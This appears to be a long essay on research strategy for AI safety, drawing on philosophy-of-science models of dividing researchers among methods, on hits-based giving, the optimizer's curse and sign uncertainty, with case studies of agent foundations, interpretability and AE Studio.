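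Research on gradual disempowerment combines distant fields. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan also found that the extra citations came from outside a paper's home discipline, so economists and political scientists might appreciate such work before AI researchers do. A funder who judges a two-year grant by its early reception will underrate this kind of paper. A delay of several years is a more serious problem in AI safety than in most sciences, because the recognition may come after the decisions the work was supposed to inform.

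Reviewers may also mark down novel ideas before any research is done. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 medical researchers each score 15 randomly assigned, anonymized research proposals from a pool of 150. Reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. The second result fits the complaint that the few people qualified to judge ambitious safety work have strong views about it. The experiment could not show whether the reviewers were wrong, since some novel proposals deserve low scores.

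Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) come closest to testing a remedy. *Incentives and Creativity* compares two ways of paying for biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people for five years at a time, gives them great freedom and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health mostly fund specific projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance of failure. The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career awards, weighting the second group to resemble the first. HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than expected and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, which suggests they took bigger risks.

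HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and it may have spotted promise that the statistics did not capture. Its scientists also received more money and prestige, so patience may explain only part of the result. Because they were already very successful, the study is good evidence for giving established safety researchers longer grants, but it offers little evidence about someone like Alice, who has just left university.

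*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a survey that asked academics in the United States how they would use hypothetical grants of random size and length. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, and even then the effect was small. Few people in AI safety have anything like tenure. The MATS commenter hoped to give some newcomers one or two years of unconditional funding in place of six-month grants, but the survey results suggest that many would still choose the safer project, because they would need something to show when the money ran out.

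## How a field should divide its researchers

Incentives may push too many researchers towards safe problems, but how many should work on something else is a separate question. Philosophers of science have studied it using simple models of a community that can approach a problem in more than one way.

Kitcher (1990) argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a community can do worse when all its members follow the evidence than when a few hold out. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift because geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could be large enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. In Kitcher's view, geology was better off with a small minority working on drift than with nobody, even if each of them was making a poor bet. His argument doesn't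 depend on the continents having turned out to move, or on du Toit having read the evidence better than his colleagues.

### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose ten researchers want to solve one problem and can choose between two methods, which succeed or fail independently. With n people working on it, the first method succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.3n)), and the second with probability 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.3n)). As more people join, these probabilities approach ceilings of 0.8 and 0.5. One person gets a method 26% of the way to its ceiling, three people 59%, seven 88% and ten 95%.

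The first method is more likely to succeed than the second when the same number of people work on each, so if ten researchers each pick the more promising method, they will all choose the first. Together they have a 76% chance of solving the problem. But the tenth person adds only 1.4 percentage points to that chance, and would have a 13% chance of success working alone on the second method. Moving that person raises the group's chance to 78%. It peaks at 79% with seven people on the first method and three on the second.

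The gain from dividing is small here because both methods may succeed, in which case one of the successes was unnecessary. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, which makes the case for dividing much stronger. Under that assumption, one of the ten researchers should move to the second method if its ceiling is at least about a fifteenth of the first's. If the methods are instead independent and the first ceiling is 0.8, the second has to be above 0.21, or about a quarter of the first. Backing an unpromising approach therefore makes most sense when it would work in exactly the cases where the more promising one fails.

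These are rival methods for reaching one goal, as two techniques for detecting deception in an AI might be. Jailbreaks and gradual disempowerment are separate problems, and solving one does not remove the need to solve the other. If both must be solved, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances of solving each. With the same formulas, putting all ten researchers on the first problem gives no chance of success, a 7 to 3 split gives 0.21 and an even split gives 0.24. The even split is best whatever the two ceilings are, provided that both problems respond equally quickly to effort. So the case for spreading out is stronger for bottleneck problems than for rival methods, but someone has to show that the neglected problem is a bottleneck.

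### Whether credit can do the dividing

Nobody assigns scientists to methods, so Kitcher asks whether selfish motives could produce a good division. He imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win. Each chemist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, which makes a crowded method less attractive.

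In the ten-researcher example, suppose each successful method earns one unit of credit, shared equally among the people working on it. With seven people on the first method and three on the second, each researcher on the first can expect 0.100 units and each on the second 0.099. A researcher who moved from the first to the second could expect 0.087, and one who moved the other way 0.091, so nobody gains by switching. Researchers who want only credit can therefore reach the best division, which they would miss if they all picked the more promising method.

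Science usually credits a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way of spreading researchers across programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that it works especially well when a second success would add little to the first.

The match between credit and the common good isn't exact, though. Suppose a single unit of credit goes to the first method to succeed, and each method is equally likely to be first if both do. Nine researchers then settle on the stronger method and one on the weaker, because people on the weaker method often lose the credit even when their method works. That is still better than having all ten on the stronger method, but it leaves the weaker one two people short. Strevens later examined how the priority rule might fail to get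 scientists working on the right things in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013).

A good division is harder to reach when a method needs several people to make much progress. Under Kitcher's second formula, which covers this case, if four people are enough to reach a method's ceiling, one person gets only 16% of the way and two get half. With the same ceilings of 0.8 and 0.5, everyone on the first method expects 0.080 units of credit, and someone who left alone would expect 0.078. So nobody leaves, although a 6 to 4 split would raise the community's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.90. Two people who left together would expect 0.125 each. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. In AI safety, an organisation or funder could do the same by hiring a team for a neglected problem.

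Credit works this way only in parts of AI safety. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. A researcher who halves the success rate of a set of jailbreaks can show the result to anyone, but no single result will show that gradual disempowerment is solved. Credit is therefore much easier to earn on obvious problems. Researchers also need jobs and grants long before they succeed, and these tend to go to people with visible progress, as the previous section described.

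Strevens's condition about second successes often fails too. A second filter against jailbreaks is useful because an attacker then has to beat both, and an independent check on a safety test may be as valuable as the test itself. Rewards for being first can also make results worse. Lab Manager's *How to Foster Innovation in Science* describes a model, presented by Leonid Tiokhin of Eindhoven University of Technology, in which scientists who lose a lot by being scooped rush their studies and produce less reliable results. In AI safety, a rushed study could wrongly convince a company that a dangerous model is safe.

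Many safety researchers care more about preventing a disaster than about credit. A forum essay, *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, objects that Kitcher underrates such people. It argues that someone who wants the truth has the same reason to enter a neglected area as someone who wants credit, since more remains to be found there. Kitcher allows for researchers who, for the community's sake, pursue a theory they think is inferior, but he regards this as an altruistic ideal that differs from the usual idea of a rational scientist.

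Altruistic researchers still need to know what everyone else is working on. If all ten notice that nobody is using the second method and switch to it on the same day, the community's chance of success falls to 0.48. Researchers competing for credit can make the same mistake, but people who share a goal can at least tell each other what they plan to do.

### Followers, mavericks and a programming error

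Researchers rarely know a method's chance of success in advance, so *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who learn an approach's value only by trying it or by seeing what others have found. The possible approaches to a topic form a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for one combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and its height represents how important that approach's findings would be. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. Scientists start on the flat part and can see only nearby squares.

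The simulation has three kinds of scientist:

- Controls ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises, and step back and turn in a random direction when it falls.
- Followers look at the eight squares around them for any that somebody has already visited. If one of these is higher than their own, they move there. Otherwise they try an unvisited square, or stop if there is none.
- Mavericks prefer unvisited squares as long as their last move did not take them downhill. If it did, they step back and turn in a random direction.

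Groups of ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of runs, taking 80 rounds on average. Groups of ten followers never found both, and groups of 200 did so only 12% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had visited 17% of the valuable squares, while 400 mavericks had visited 90% after 200 rounds.

Weisberg and Muldoon also added ten mavericks to 400 followers, which raised the share of valuable squares visited to 28%. They believed the mavericks were drawing stuck followers into better territory, and concluded that the ideal community has many followers and a few mavericks. Their argument for keeping any followers relied on mavericks being more expensive, since they can't borrow their neighbours' techniques and equipment. This is plausible, but the simulation doesn't include the cost of research.

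Much of this turned out to be a programming error. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original code and found that followers moved to a visited square if it was at least as high as their own, although the published rule required it to be higher. A lone follower on flat ground would step onto a new square, step back because the square it had just left was equally high, and alternate between the two forever. The controls also had a fault, and stood still 98% of the time on flat ground.

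With the rules working as described, scientists who ignored each other (the controls) did better than those who deliberately sought novelty (the mavericks). Groups of ten controls found both summits in every run, compared with 79% of runs for ten followers and 75% for ten mavericks. In groups of 100, all three kinds always found both summits, but the controls were fastest, with a median of 41 rounds, compared with 52 for followers and 54 for mavericks.

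Alexander and colleagues counted the discoveries of each group separately. A population of 100 followers visited 23% of the valuable squares without mavericks and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks added their own discoveries but did not make the followers more productive. A new strategy, in which scientists walk straight on but swerve away from anyone too close, was slightly faster than the controls in groups of 100, with a median of 37 rounds. When the scientists also turned to match their colleagues' direction, they were slower, with a median of 57. Scientists using both strategies were helped by occasionally guessing the direction of the nearest summit.

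The critique removes one popular argument for diversity, though Alexander and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't arguing diversity is useless. They also note that avoiding explored ground can backfire if earlier explorers made mistakes, because a maverick will stay away from a summit that somebody has wrongly reported as flat. This risk seems real in AI safety, which has few researchers and many abandoned attempts. Repeating a failed approach with better tools may do more good than insisting on a new topic.

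Later work better supports not always following the current favourite. *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) uses a more rugged landscape, with over a million possible solutions and many local peaks. Its 100 scientists alternate between making small improvements to their own solutions and copying from colleagues. In one community they always copy the best solution they can see, and in the other they copy a random solution that is better than their own. The second community starts more slowly but usually ends up with a better solution, because its members explore several decent regions before they converge. This advantage is less reliable when the scientists copy in every round, because nobody then has time to explore a region properly.

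When Wu put both kinds of scientist in one community, everyone eventually reached the same solution, but those who copied the best did better along the way because they benefited from the others' exploration. A field gains from people who pass up the best available option, even though each of them would do better in the short run by taking it.

### How long disagreement should last

A field benefits from what it learns only if it eventually narrows its options. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, studied this using models of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one is slightly better or slightly worse, and the doctors don't know which. They prescribe whichever they currently think is better, share their results and update their beliefs.

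If all doctors see each other's results, one unlucky batch can persuade them all to drop a better new drug. Nobody then prescribes it, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. If doctors share results with only a couple of neighbours, misleading results spread more slowly and someone is more likely to keep testing the drug. Zollman found that less connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right. Stubborn doctors had a similar effect. But combining stubbornness with sparse connections slowed learning so much that the group hardly reached agreement at all.

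Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. An influential study in 1954 convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they concentrated on acid. The bacterial theory was correct, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren did not revive it until the 1980s. If a few more researchers had stubbornly pursued it, they might have saved decades. Zollman concludes that a field needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to give each option a fair test and then ends.

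The advice to communicate less has much weaker support. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with other settings. Zollman had assumed that the better drug works 50.1% of the time. With ten doctors who each run 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of poor communication falls below two percentage points if the better drug works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. The advantage also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, full communication led to the right answer in 99.1% of runs, compared with 100% for the sparse network, but took 20 rounds instead of 1,977.

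The effect survives where learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data and options that are difficult to tell apart. Research on gradual disempowerment fits that description, so one discouraging paper could do more damage there than in a field with thousands of researchers. But Rosenstock and colleagues note that it would be odd to share less data when data is scarce. They would rather have stubborn or exploratory researchers, or a rule that nobody drops a theory until a set amount of evidence is in. The need for transient diversity held up in all the models they discuss.

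Few ways to create such diversity are practical. Cutting back on conferences and publications would slow research down, and it could split a field into camps that never agree. Encouraging stubbornness is risky because nobody can control how stubborn researchers become, and stubborn experts can be wrong for decades. Recruiting people from different backgrounds and taking their work seriously has fewer drawbacks, and they may ask questions that nobody else has asked. If AI companies published more of their safety research, outsiders could learn from it and avoid repeating it.

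Funders can most directly influence how a field divides its researchers. They can put most of their money into the leading approaches and reserve a smaller share for plausible alternatives, so that work on them continues without anyone having to hide results or ignore evidence. Where experts disagree about which alternatives are plausible, funders could choose among credible proposals by lottery, so that one reviewer's taste doesn't decide everything. Wu also suggests funding some exploratory work at all times. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, found that rewarding researchers for taking risks made a small but significant difference to a simulated community's progress.

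This could work in AI safety because a few large funders supply much of the independent money. But relying on so few funders is dangerous if they all back only their best guess, which would be like putting all ten researchers on the first method. Funders should also compensate people who work on less promising methods, for example with longer contracts, because those people accept a high chance of failure for everyone's benefit.

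### What the field's needs imply for one person

A field can need diversity and already have enough of it. Suppose an eleventh researcher joins the original ten-person community. The table shows how much the newcomer would increase the community's chance of success by working on each method.

| Current split (first method to second) | Current chance of success | Gain from joining the first method | Gain from joining the second method |
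|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 76.0% | 1.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 9 to 1 | 77.9% | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 8 to 2 | 78.9% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 7 to 3 | 79.0% | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 6 to 4 | 78.4% | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

At 9 to 1, the newcomer does twice as much good on the second method. At 6 to 4, the second method still has fewer people, but it already has too many for what it can deliver. The newcomer should then join the majority, even if everyone there agrees that the field needs people on the second method.

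The right number also depends on how promising the neglected method is. If all ten researchers are working on the first method, a newcomer should join them unless the second method's ceiling is above about 17%, and we can't tell whether it is from a general argument for diversity.

For separate problems, the logarithmic model from the section on neglect implies that the number of researchers on each should be proportional to its importance and tractability combined. Suppose someone thinks that gradual disempowerment scores a tenth as high on this measure as safeguards against jailbreaks, which have at least 100 people. Gradual disempowerment should then have about ten. The estimates given earlier ranged from two people to perhaps 20 if work under other labels counts, so it could have too few or too many. A newcomer with these views would therefore learn more from a careful headcount than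 from another argument for diversity.

A count of the people working on a problem should include those about to join. If eight newcomers each see two people working on it and join, the total reaches ten, but if 30 do so, most of them would have done more good elsewhere. Newcomers can reduce this risk by asking funders and existing teams who else plans to start.

Someone who joins the neglected side should expect to fail more often than colleagues on the favoured side. In the 7 to 3 community, the three people on the second method have a 30% chance of success. Their work makes the difference only if they succeed and the first method fails, which has a 9% chance of happening. They are still in the right place, because moving any of them to the first method would lower the community's chance of solving the problem.

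## How far to trust high hopes for uncertain research

The usual argument for taking on work that will probably fail is that a few enormous successes can make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy published the best-known version of this argument in 2016, in an essay on "hits-based giving" by Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation. Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both would prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally promising. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

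Karnofsky's examples come from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and thereby saving over a billion people from starvation. According to one biographer, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the combined contraceptive pill. A funder who backed one such project and a large number of failures would still have achieved a great deal per dollar.

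### What hits-based giving requires

The argument holds only if returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects do much of the total good, and if funders have some ability to pick those projects. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, pointed out that without this ability, hits-based giving becomes random giving and gets average results.

Suppose 100 risky projects cost the same, and one of them will do 1,000 units of good while the others do none. A reliable alternative does 20 units. A funder who picks a risky project at random can expect 10 units and should choose the reliable one. A funder who can discard 75 of the duds can expect 40 units from any of the remaining 25. Discarding 50 duds is enough to break even, which does not seem to take much skill. But if the winner would do only 200 units of good, the funder has to discard 90 duds to break even, so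 the skill required depends on how large the rare successes are.

Open Philanthropy proposed that this skill comes from deep knowledge. Karnofsky warned that a funder with a superficial understanding will be drawn to projects that better-informed people have turned down for good reasons. He wanted staff to know a field's issues and people well enough to see promise that others miss, and he preferred decisions by one well-informed person to committee compromises. But he did not want to require strong evidence, expert agreement or a high probability of success, because such rules would have excluded the great successes of the past. His advice suits a specialist much better than a newcomer, who cannot yet tell whether others have overlooked an idea or rejected it.

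The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, describes this approach somewhat more cautiously than it used to. *Hits-Based Giving* concedes that the funder's models and intuitions are probably "more often optimistic than pessimistic", and that this can be a practical reason to favour less risky work. Coefficient Giving also won't fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like. Under that rule, it could fund a project to measure people's declining influence over the economy, but it might not fund early philosophical work on why such a decline would matter.

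Its own record is mixed. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's laboratory, which wanted to use machine learning to design proteins, and Baker later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its grants for gene drives against malaria have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives. The United States never authorised most of the pandemic funding that its grantees campaigned for.

Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became the AI safety training programme MATS. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first cohort had five fellows, while MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The same letter describes the early AI grants as "highly speculative". MATS has clearly succeeded in building a field. Whether it has made a catastrophe less likely,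 which was the grant's ultimate purpose, is much harder to establish.

### The optimizer's curse

Funders and researchers choose projects using estimates of their value, and the project with the highest estimate is often overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased, because people who pick the option that looks best tend to pick one that was overestimated by chance.

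If three projects have equal value and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. The curse weakens as the true values move apart, because the best project then has the highest estimate more often. The table gives figures from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after finding an error in their simulation. Their original paper gave an expected disappointment of only 0.22 when the separation was 1.

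| Gap between one project's true value and the next | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that someone disappointed by a choice may still have made the best decision available and merely expected too much from it. If all the estimates are equally noisy, correcting them lowers the figures but doesn't change their order.

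The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects, half of them well understood and half speculative. Both kinds saved the same number of lives on average, with the same spread, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative project ranked first 93% of the time, and an evaluator who trusted the ranking chose the wrong kind of project about 70% of the time. Ignoring every speculative project would have saved nearly twice as many lives as trusting the ranking.

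Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before studying the project. This starting expectation is the prior. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the correction is:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (standard error ÷ spread of true values)²)

The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

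Suppose that safety projects do 1 unit of good on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher estimates that a project on jailbreaks would do 2 units, with a standard error of 0.5, and that a project on gradual disempowerment would do 5 units, with a standard error of 3. The calculation for each is:

- Jailbreaks: w = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, so the corrected estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.
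- Gradual disempowerment: w = 1 ÷ (1 + 3²) = 0.1, so the corrected estimate is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

The project that looked two and a half times as good now looks slightly worse. It would need an initial estimate of 9 to match the other.

This result assumes that the true values of speculative projects are no more spread out than those of ordinary ones. As titotal emphasises, the weight depends on the ratio of the error to that spread. If speculative projects have a standard deviation of 1.5 rather than 1, w rises to 0.2 and the two projects tie at 1.8. With a standard deviation of 3, gradual disempowerment wins by 3 to 1.8. If the true effects of the speculative projects in titotal's simulation were also four times as spread out, the best-looking one would save about four times as many lives as the best-looking ordinary project. Believers in hits-based giving think that ambitious projects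 do differ this much, so anyone who applies the correction with an ordinary spread is assuming that they are wrong.

### Heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, extreme successes are also almost impossible. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, fewer than one project in 30,000 would do more than 5 units of good. Someone who assumes this distribution will attribute nearly any very high estimate to error. But if a few projects do vastly more good than the rest, a very high estimate is more likely to be true.

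In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Meta, where teams test product changes on users and launch those that appear to work. With a normal prior, the correction subtracts an amount proportional to the estimate's distance from the prior mean. Their method uses a heavy-tailed prior, so the amount subtracted eventually shrinks towards zero as the estimate becomes more extreme. They found that when true effects are heavy-tailed, the normal correction can do worse than taking every estimate at face value.

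A heavy-tailed prior reverses the ranking in the worked example again. With a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, in place of the normal prior, and with the middle half of projects in the same range as before, the estimates become about 1.7 for jailbreaks and about 1.8 for gradual disempowerment. Two people with the same evidence could therefore rank the projects differently because they disagree about how common enormous successes are. That disagreement is hard to settle, since enormous successes are rare on either view.

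Errors can have heavy tails too, which makes the curse worse. An estimate of the value of research on gradual disempowerment is the product of several guesses: how likely the problem is, how bad it would be, how much research could help and whether anyone would use the results. If each of these four guesses is three times too high, the estimate is 81 times too high. Errors this large can easily exceed the real differences between projects, and the highest estimates will then mostly be the ones with the largest errors.

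Often nobody knows how noisy an estimate is. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and estimates are equally likely to have a standard error of 1 or 3. If we can't tell which, an estimate of 2 implies a true value of about 0.6, but an estimate of 4 implies only about 0.53. The higher estimate is less encouraging because it very probably has the larger standard error. A claim that some neglected problem is thousands of times more important than the alternatives can lose credibility in the same way.

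Even evaluators with much better data find it difficult to correct for the optimizer's curse. titotal reports that GiveWell, which bases its charity recommendations largely on controlled trials, makes no general adjustment for it. GiveWell does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence for long-term income gains comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. AI safety has no comparable set of past estimates and measured results, so researchers would have to guess at a multiplier, which may introduce a larger error than the curse itself.

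Obvious work escapes the curse only if its value is easy to estimate, and measurable results don't guarantee that. A test with a few hundred prompts can show fairly precisely that a filter halves the success rate of jailbreaks, but not how many attacks the filter will prevent or whether an attacker would have found another model. If this uncertainty raises the standard error for the jailbreak project from 0.5 to 2, the corrected estimate falls from 1.8 to 1.2, below the 1.4 for gradual disempowerment. The two estimates may also share errors, for example about how soon powerful AI will arrive. These weaken the curse because they raise or lower both estimates together.

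### Work that might do harm

Safety research can also make matters worse, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. Sometimes nobody can say whether a piece of work does good or harm overall, which is called sign uncertainty. Karnofsky noted that his examples of great philanthropic successes showed how large their effects were, not whether those effects were good.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence how it handled safety. Critics believe the grant helped create one of the main competitors in a dangerous race. OpenAI clearly became important, but people still disagree about whether the grant did more good than harm. Early work on RLHF was also clearly important, and its overall effect is still disputed too.

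If a project has a probability p of doing G units of good and otherwise does H units of harm, its expected value is:

p × G − (1 − p) × H

If a project has a 55% chance (p) of doing 100 units of good (G) and otherwise does 100 units of harm (H), its expected value is 10 units. Making both G and H ten times larger raises that to 100. But if p is really 45%, the same change turns an expected loss of 10 into a loss of 100. High stakes therefore strengthen the case for a project only if we can judge whether its expected value is positive.

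One critic of AE Studio, a software company that funds unusual alignment research, proposed assessing research agendas by their potential for harm as well as the usual factors of importance, neglectedness and tractability. The critic warned about technology that connects brains to computers, which might help people communicate what they want from AI but could also help an AI manipulate them. AE Studio accepted that such work required a careful balance between benefits and risks. It replied that other companies would build the technology anyway, with worse motives, and that its own contribution to AI capabilities would be negligible compared with theirs.

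The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it could be used to excuse almost any project in a fast-moving industry. If AE Studio's influence is too small to speed up dangerous technology, it may also be too small to make that technology safer. The company needs some reason to expect its work to do more good than harm, such as a method that makes models more honest without making them more capable.

A score for possible harm is useful if it makes researchers describe how their work could backfire. Expected harm has to be subtracted from the usual product rather than included as another factor between 0 and 1, because multiplying a positive number by such a factor can never make it negative. Karnofsky's advice to imagine both the best and the worst plausible case is a simpler way to start. He suggested that if the worst case is bad, a funder should spend more time on counterarguments before going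 ahead.

### Considerations nobody has thought of

A list of ways an AI intervention could backfire can include only those somebody has imagined. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about altruistic decisions under deep uncertainty, argues that this leaves us clueless about AI interventions, meaning that we have no good reason to think an intervention does more good than harm once we count all its effects on everyone, including people in the distant future.

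His argument begins with unawareness. Work on AI could affect the whole future of civilisation, and we have never conceived of many of the possible consequences, or have only a vague idea of them. An estimate of the work's value must allow for these consequences, but we have no evidence that would justify a precise figure for them, so the estimate should be a range. He thinks the range for AI interventions includes both net benefit and net harm.

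Suppose the known considerations favour a project by 10 units, and the unknown ones could plausibly shift its expected value by up to 50 units in either direction. The total then lies between −40 and 60. Adding 1 unit of certain benefit would break an ordinary tie, but here it only moves the range to between −39 and 61, leaving it just as unclear whether to favour the project.

The obvious objection is that unknown considerations are as likely to be good as bad, so their expected value is zero and we should decide based on the known 10 units. DiGiovanni argues that we have no right to assume such an exact balance, since assigning zero is as precise a claim as assigning 7 or −12. The history of AI safety offers some support for his view, since people who warned about powerful AI did not expect their warnings to help inspire the founders of OpenAI.

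But the argument depends heavily on how wide the range should be. People often make decisions with unforeseen consequences, and some, such as vaccinating children against smallpox, have turned out well for reasons their supporters gave in advance. If past surprises were usually smaller than the expected benefits, a range of 5 to 15 might be reasonable, though it might still be impossible to rule out one of −10 to 30. Nobody has a convincing way to measure how large the surprises would be for events without precedent. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore stronger against confident claims about the distant future than against claims about the next few years.

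We are also clueless about the long-term effects of obvious work if we judge it by the same standard. Better protection against jailbreaks might prevent a biological attack, but it might also speed up deployment, as Dai fears, or help a few companies decide what everyone else may ask. These effects could influence who controls AI for a very long time. Work on gradual disempowerment has similar problems, since a good measure of human influence would help governments protect that influence but also help a would-be autocrat track its removal.

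Someone who gives special weight to foreseeable effects on people alive today can still prefer the jailbreak work. That preference would come from a view about ethics, or about which consequences we can fairly hold a researcher responsible for, and not from knowing that the work has better effects overall.

### Good bets and good results

Past bets can also help test high hopes, but a single result is weak evidence of whether the original decision was good. Suppose a researcher makes four bets and gives each a 10% chance of success. If that estimate is right, all four will fail 66% of the time. If the true chance is only 1%, all four will fail 96% of the time. Four failures are therefore only weak evidence of overconfidence. It is more useful to ask what people knew when they started, whether they noticed when something wasn't working, and what was lost when a bet failed.

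### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the study of what it means for a system to have goals, how the system should reason about itself, and how it should act when others can predict its choices. MIRI led this work from the early 2010s, when nobody knew which kind of AI would become powerful. A theory that applied to every kind would still hold if the technology changed, and it might let people understand a dangerous system before they built one.

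The work produced some striking mathematics. A 2013 paper by Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed that a logical system can come very close to defining truth for its own statements by assigning probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. A classic theorem rules out an exact definition. Related work showed how two programs that can read each other's code may cooperate by each proving that the other will.

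Companies then built powerful AI by training huge neural networks, and these theorems do not explain how to make such networks safe. Someone who came up with the main result behind the work on cooperating programs values the field as mathematics and philosophy, but sees little connection between it and the AI that companies are now developing.

Researchers disagree about whether a useful theory of intelligence is possible. One sceptic thinks intelligence is probably too complicated for laws like those of physics, and that any such theory would need absurd simplifications. A defender replies that motion, life and computation also looked hopelessly messy before Newton, Darwin and Turing. That comparison is encouraging, but we remember those subjects because somebody found the theory, and many others are still messy after centuries of work.

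A small investment in agent foundations looks like a reasonable decision, because it cost little and, when it failed, left theorems rather than dangerous machines. MIRI's wider plan was riskier. Around 2013 it hoped that a small team would eventually use the theory to build a self-improving AI. Critics regard this as a serious strategic mistake, while a defender says that the plan would have failed safely, because the theory had to come first. The theory never advanced far enough for anyone to test that claim.

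### Mechanistic interpretability

The most ambitious goal of mechanistic interpretability is to reverse-engineer a whole model, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a finished program. If people could do that, they could look for deception directly instead of relying on how a model behaves in tests.

By 2024 much of the field's hope rested on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise, such as a particular landmark or a type of programming error. But in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that using these features to detect harmful requests worked less well than using a simple classifier trained on the model's raw internal activity. Anthropic had more success that month in tracing how a model plans a rhyme or combines facts, though its researchers said their method gave satisfying insight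 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team described their move away from complete reverse engineering. They now chose problems that mattered for making advanced AI safe, tested their progress on measurable tasks and tried simple methods first. Leo Gao, who had argued with Wentworth about streetlighting, replied within days that complete reverse engineering was still worth pursuing and that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful explanations of small parts of models.

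Interpretability has not delivered what its most optimistic supporters hoped for, but pursuing it was a more reasonable choice than that result suggests. Researchers could compare their methods with simpler ones, and when sparse autoencoders did worse, a leading team changed direction. The work also trained people and produced tools that suit more modest goals. However, it took up more researchers' time than agent foundations did, because the field attracted well over a hundred people who could have worked on something else.

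### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio has a policy of backing ideas that other researchers dismiss. About 15 people work on this programme full-time, according to Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*. They look for overlooked ideas, build quick prototypes and favour methods that would make AI both safer and more capable.

AE Studio's *Neglect* defends this policy with a calculation. It considers an argument with 1,000 links, 0.5% of which are flawed, and a critic who misjudges 2% of the links. The critic will flag about 25 links as weak, of which about 5 are flawed and 20 are sound. Just over 80% of the critic's objections are therefore mistaken, and AE Studio concludes that people who discard an idea because of a weak link are probably wrong to do so.

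The conclusion does not follow. AE Studio itself calculates that, on these figures, an argument that needs all 1,000 links to hold has only a 0.67% chance of being sound. A critic who rejects such arguments will be right about the conclusion more than 99% of the time, even if most of the specific objections are wrong. The result also depends on assuming that flaws are very rare. If 20% of the links were flawed, more than 90% of the critic's objections would be correct. AE Studio argues more convincingly that an idea with a 0.67% chance of solving alignment could still be worth trying. This is the argument for hits-based giving, and it requires the same skill at selection.

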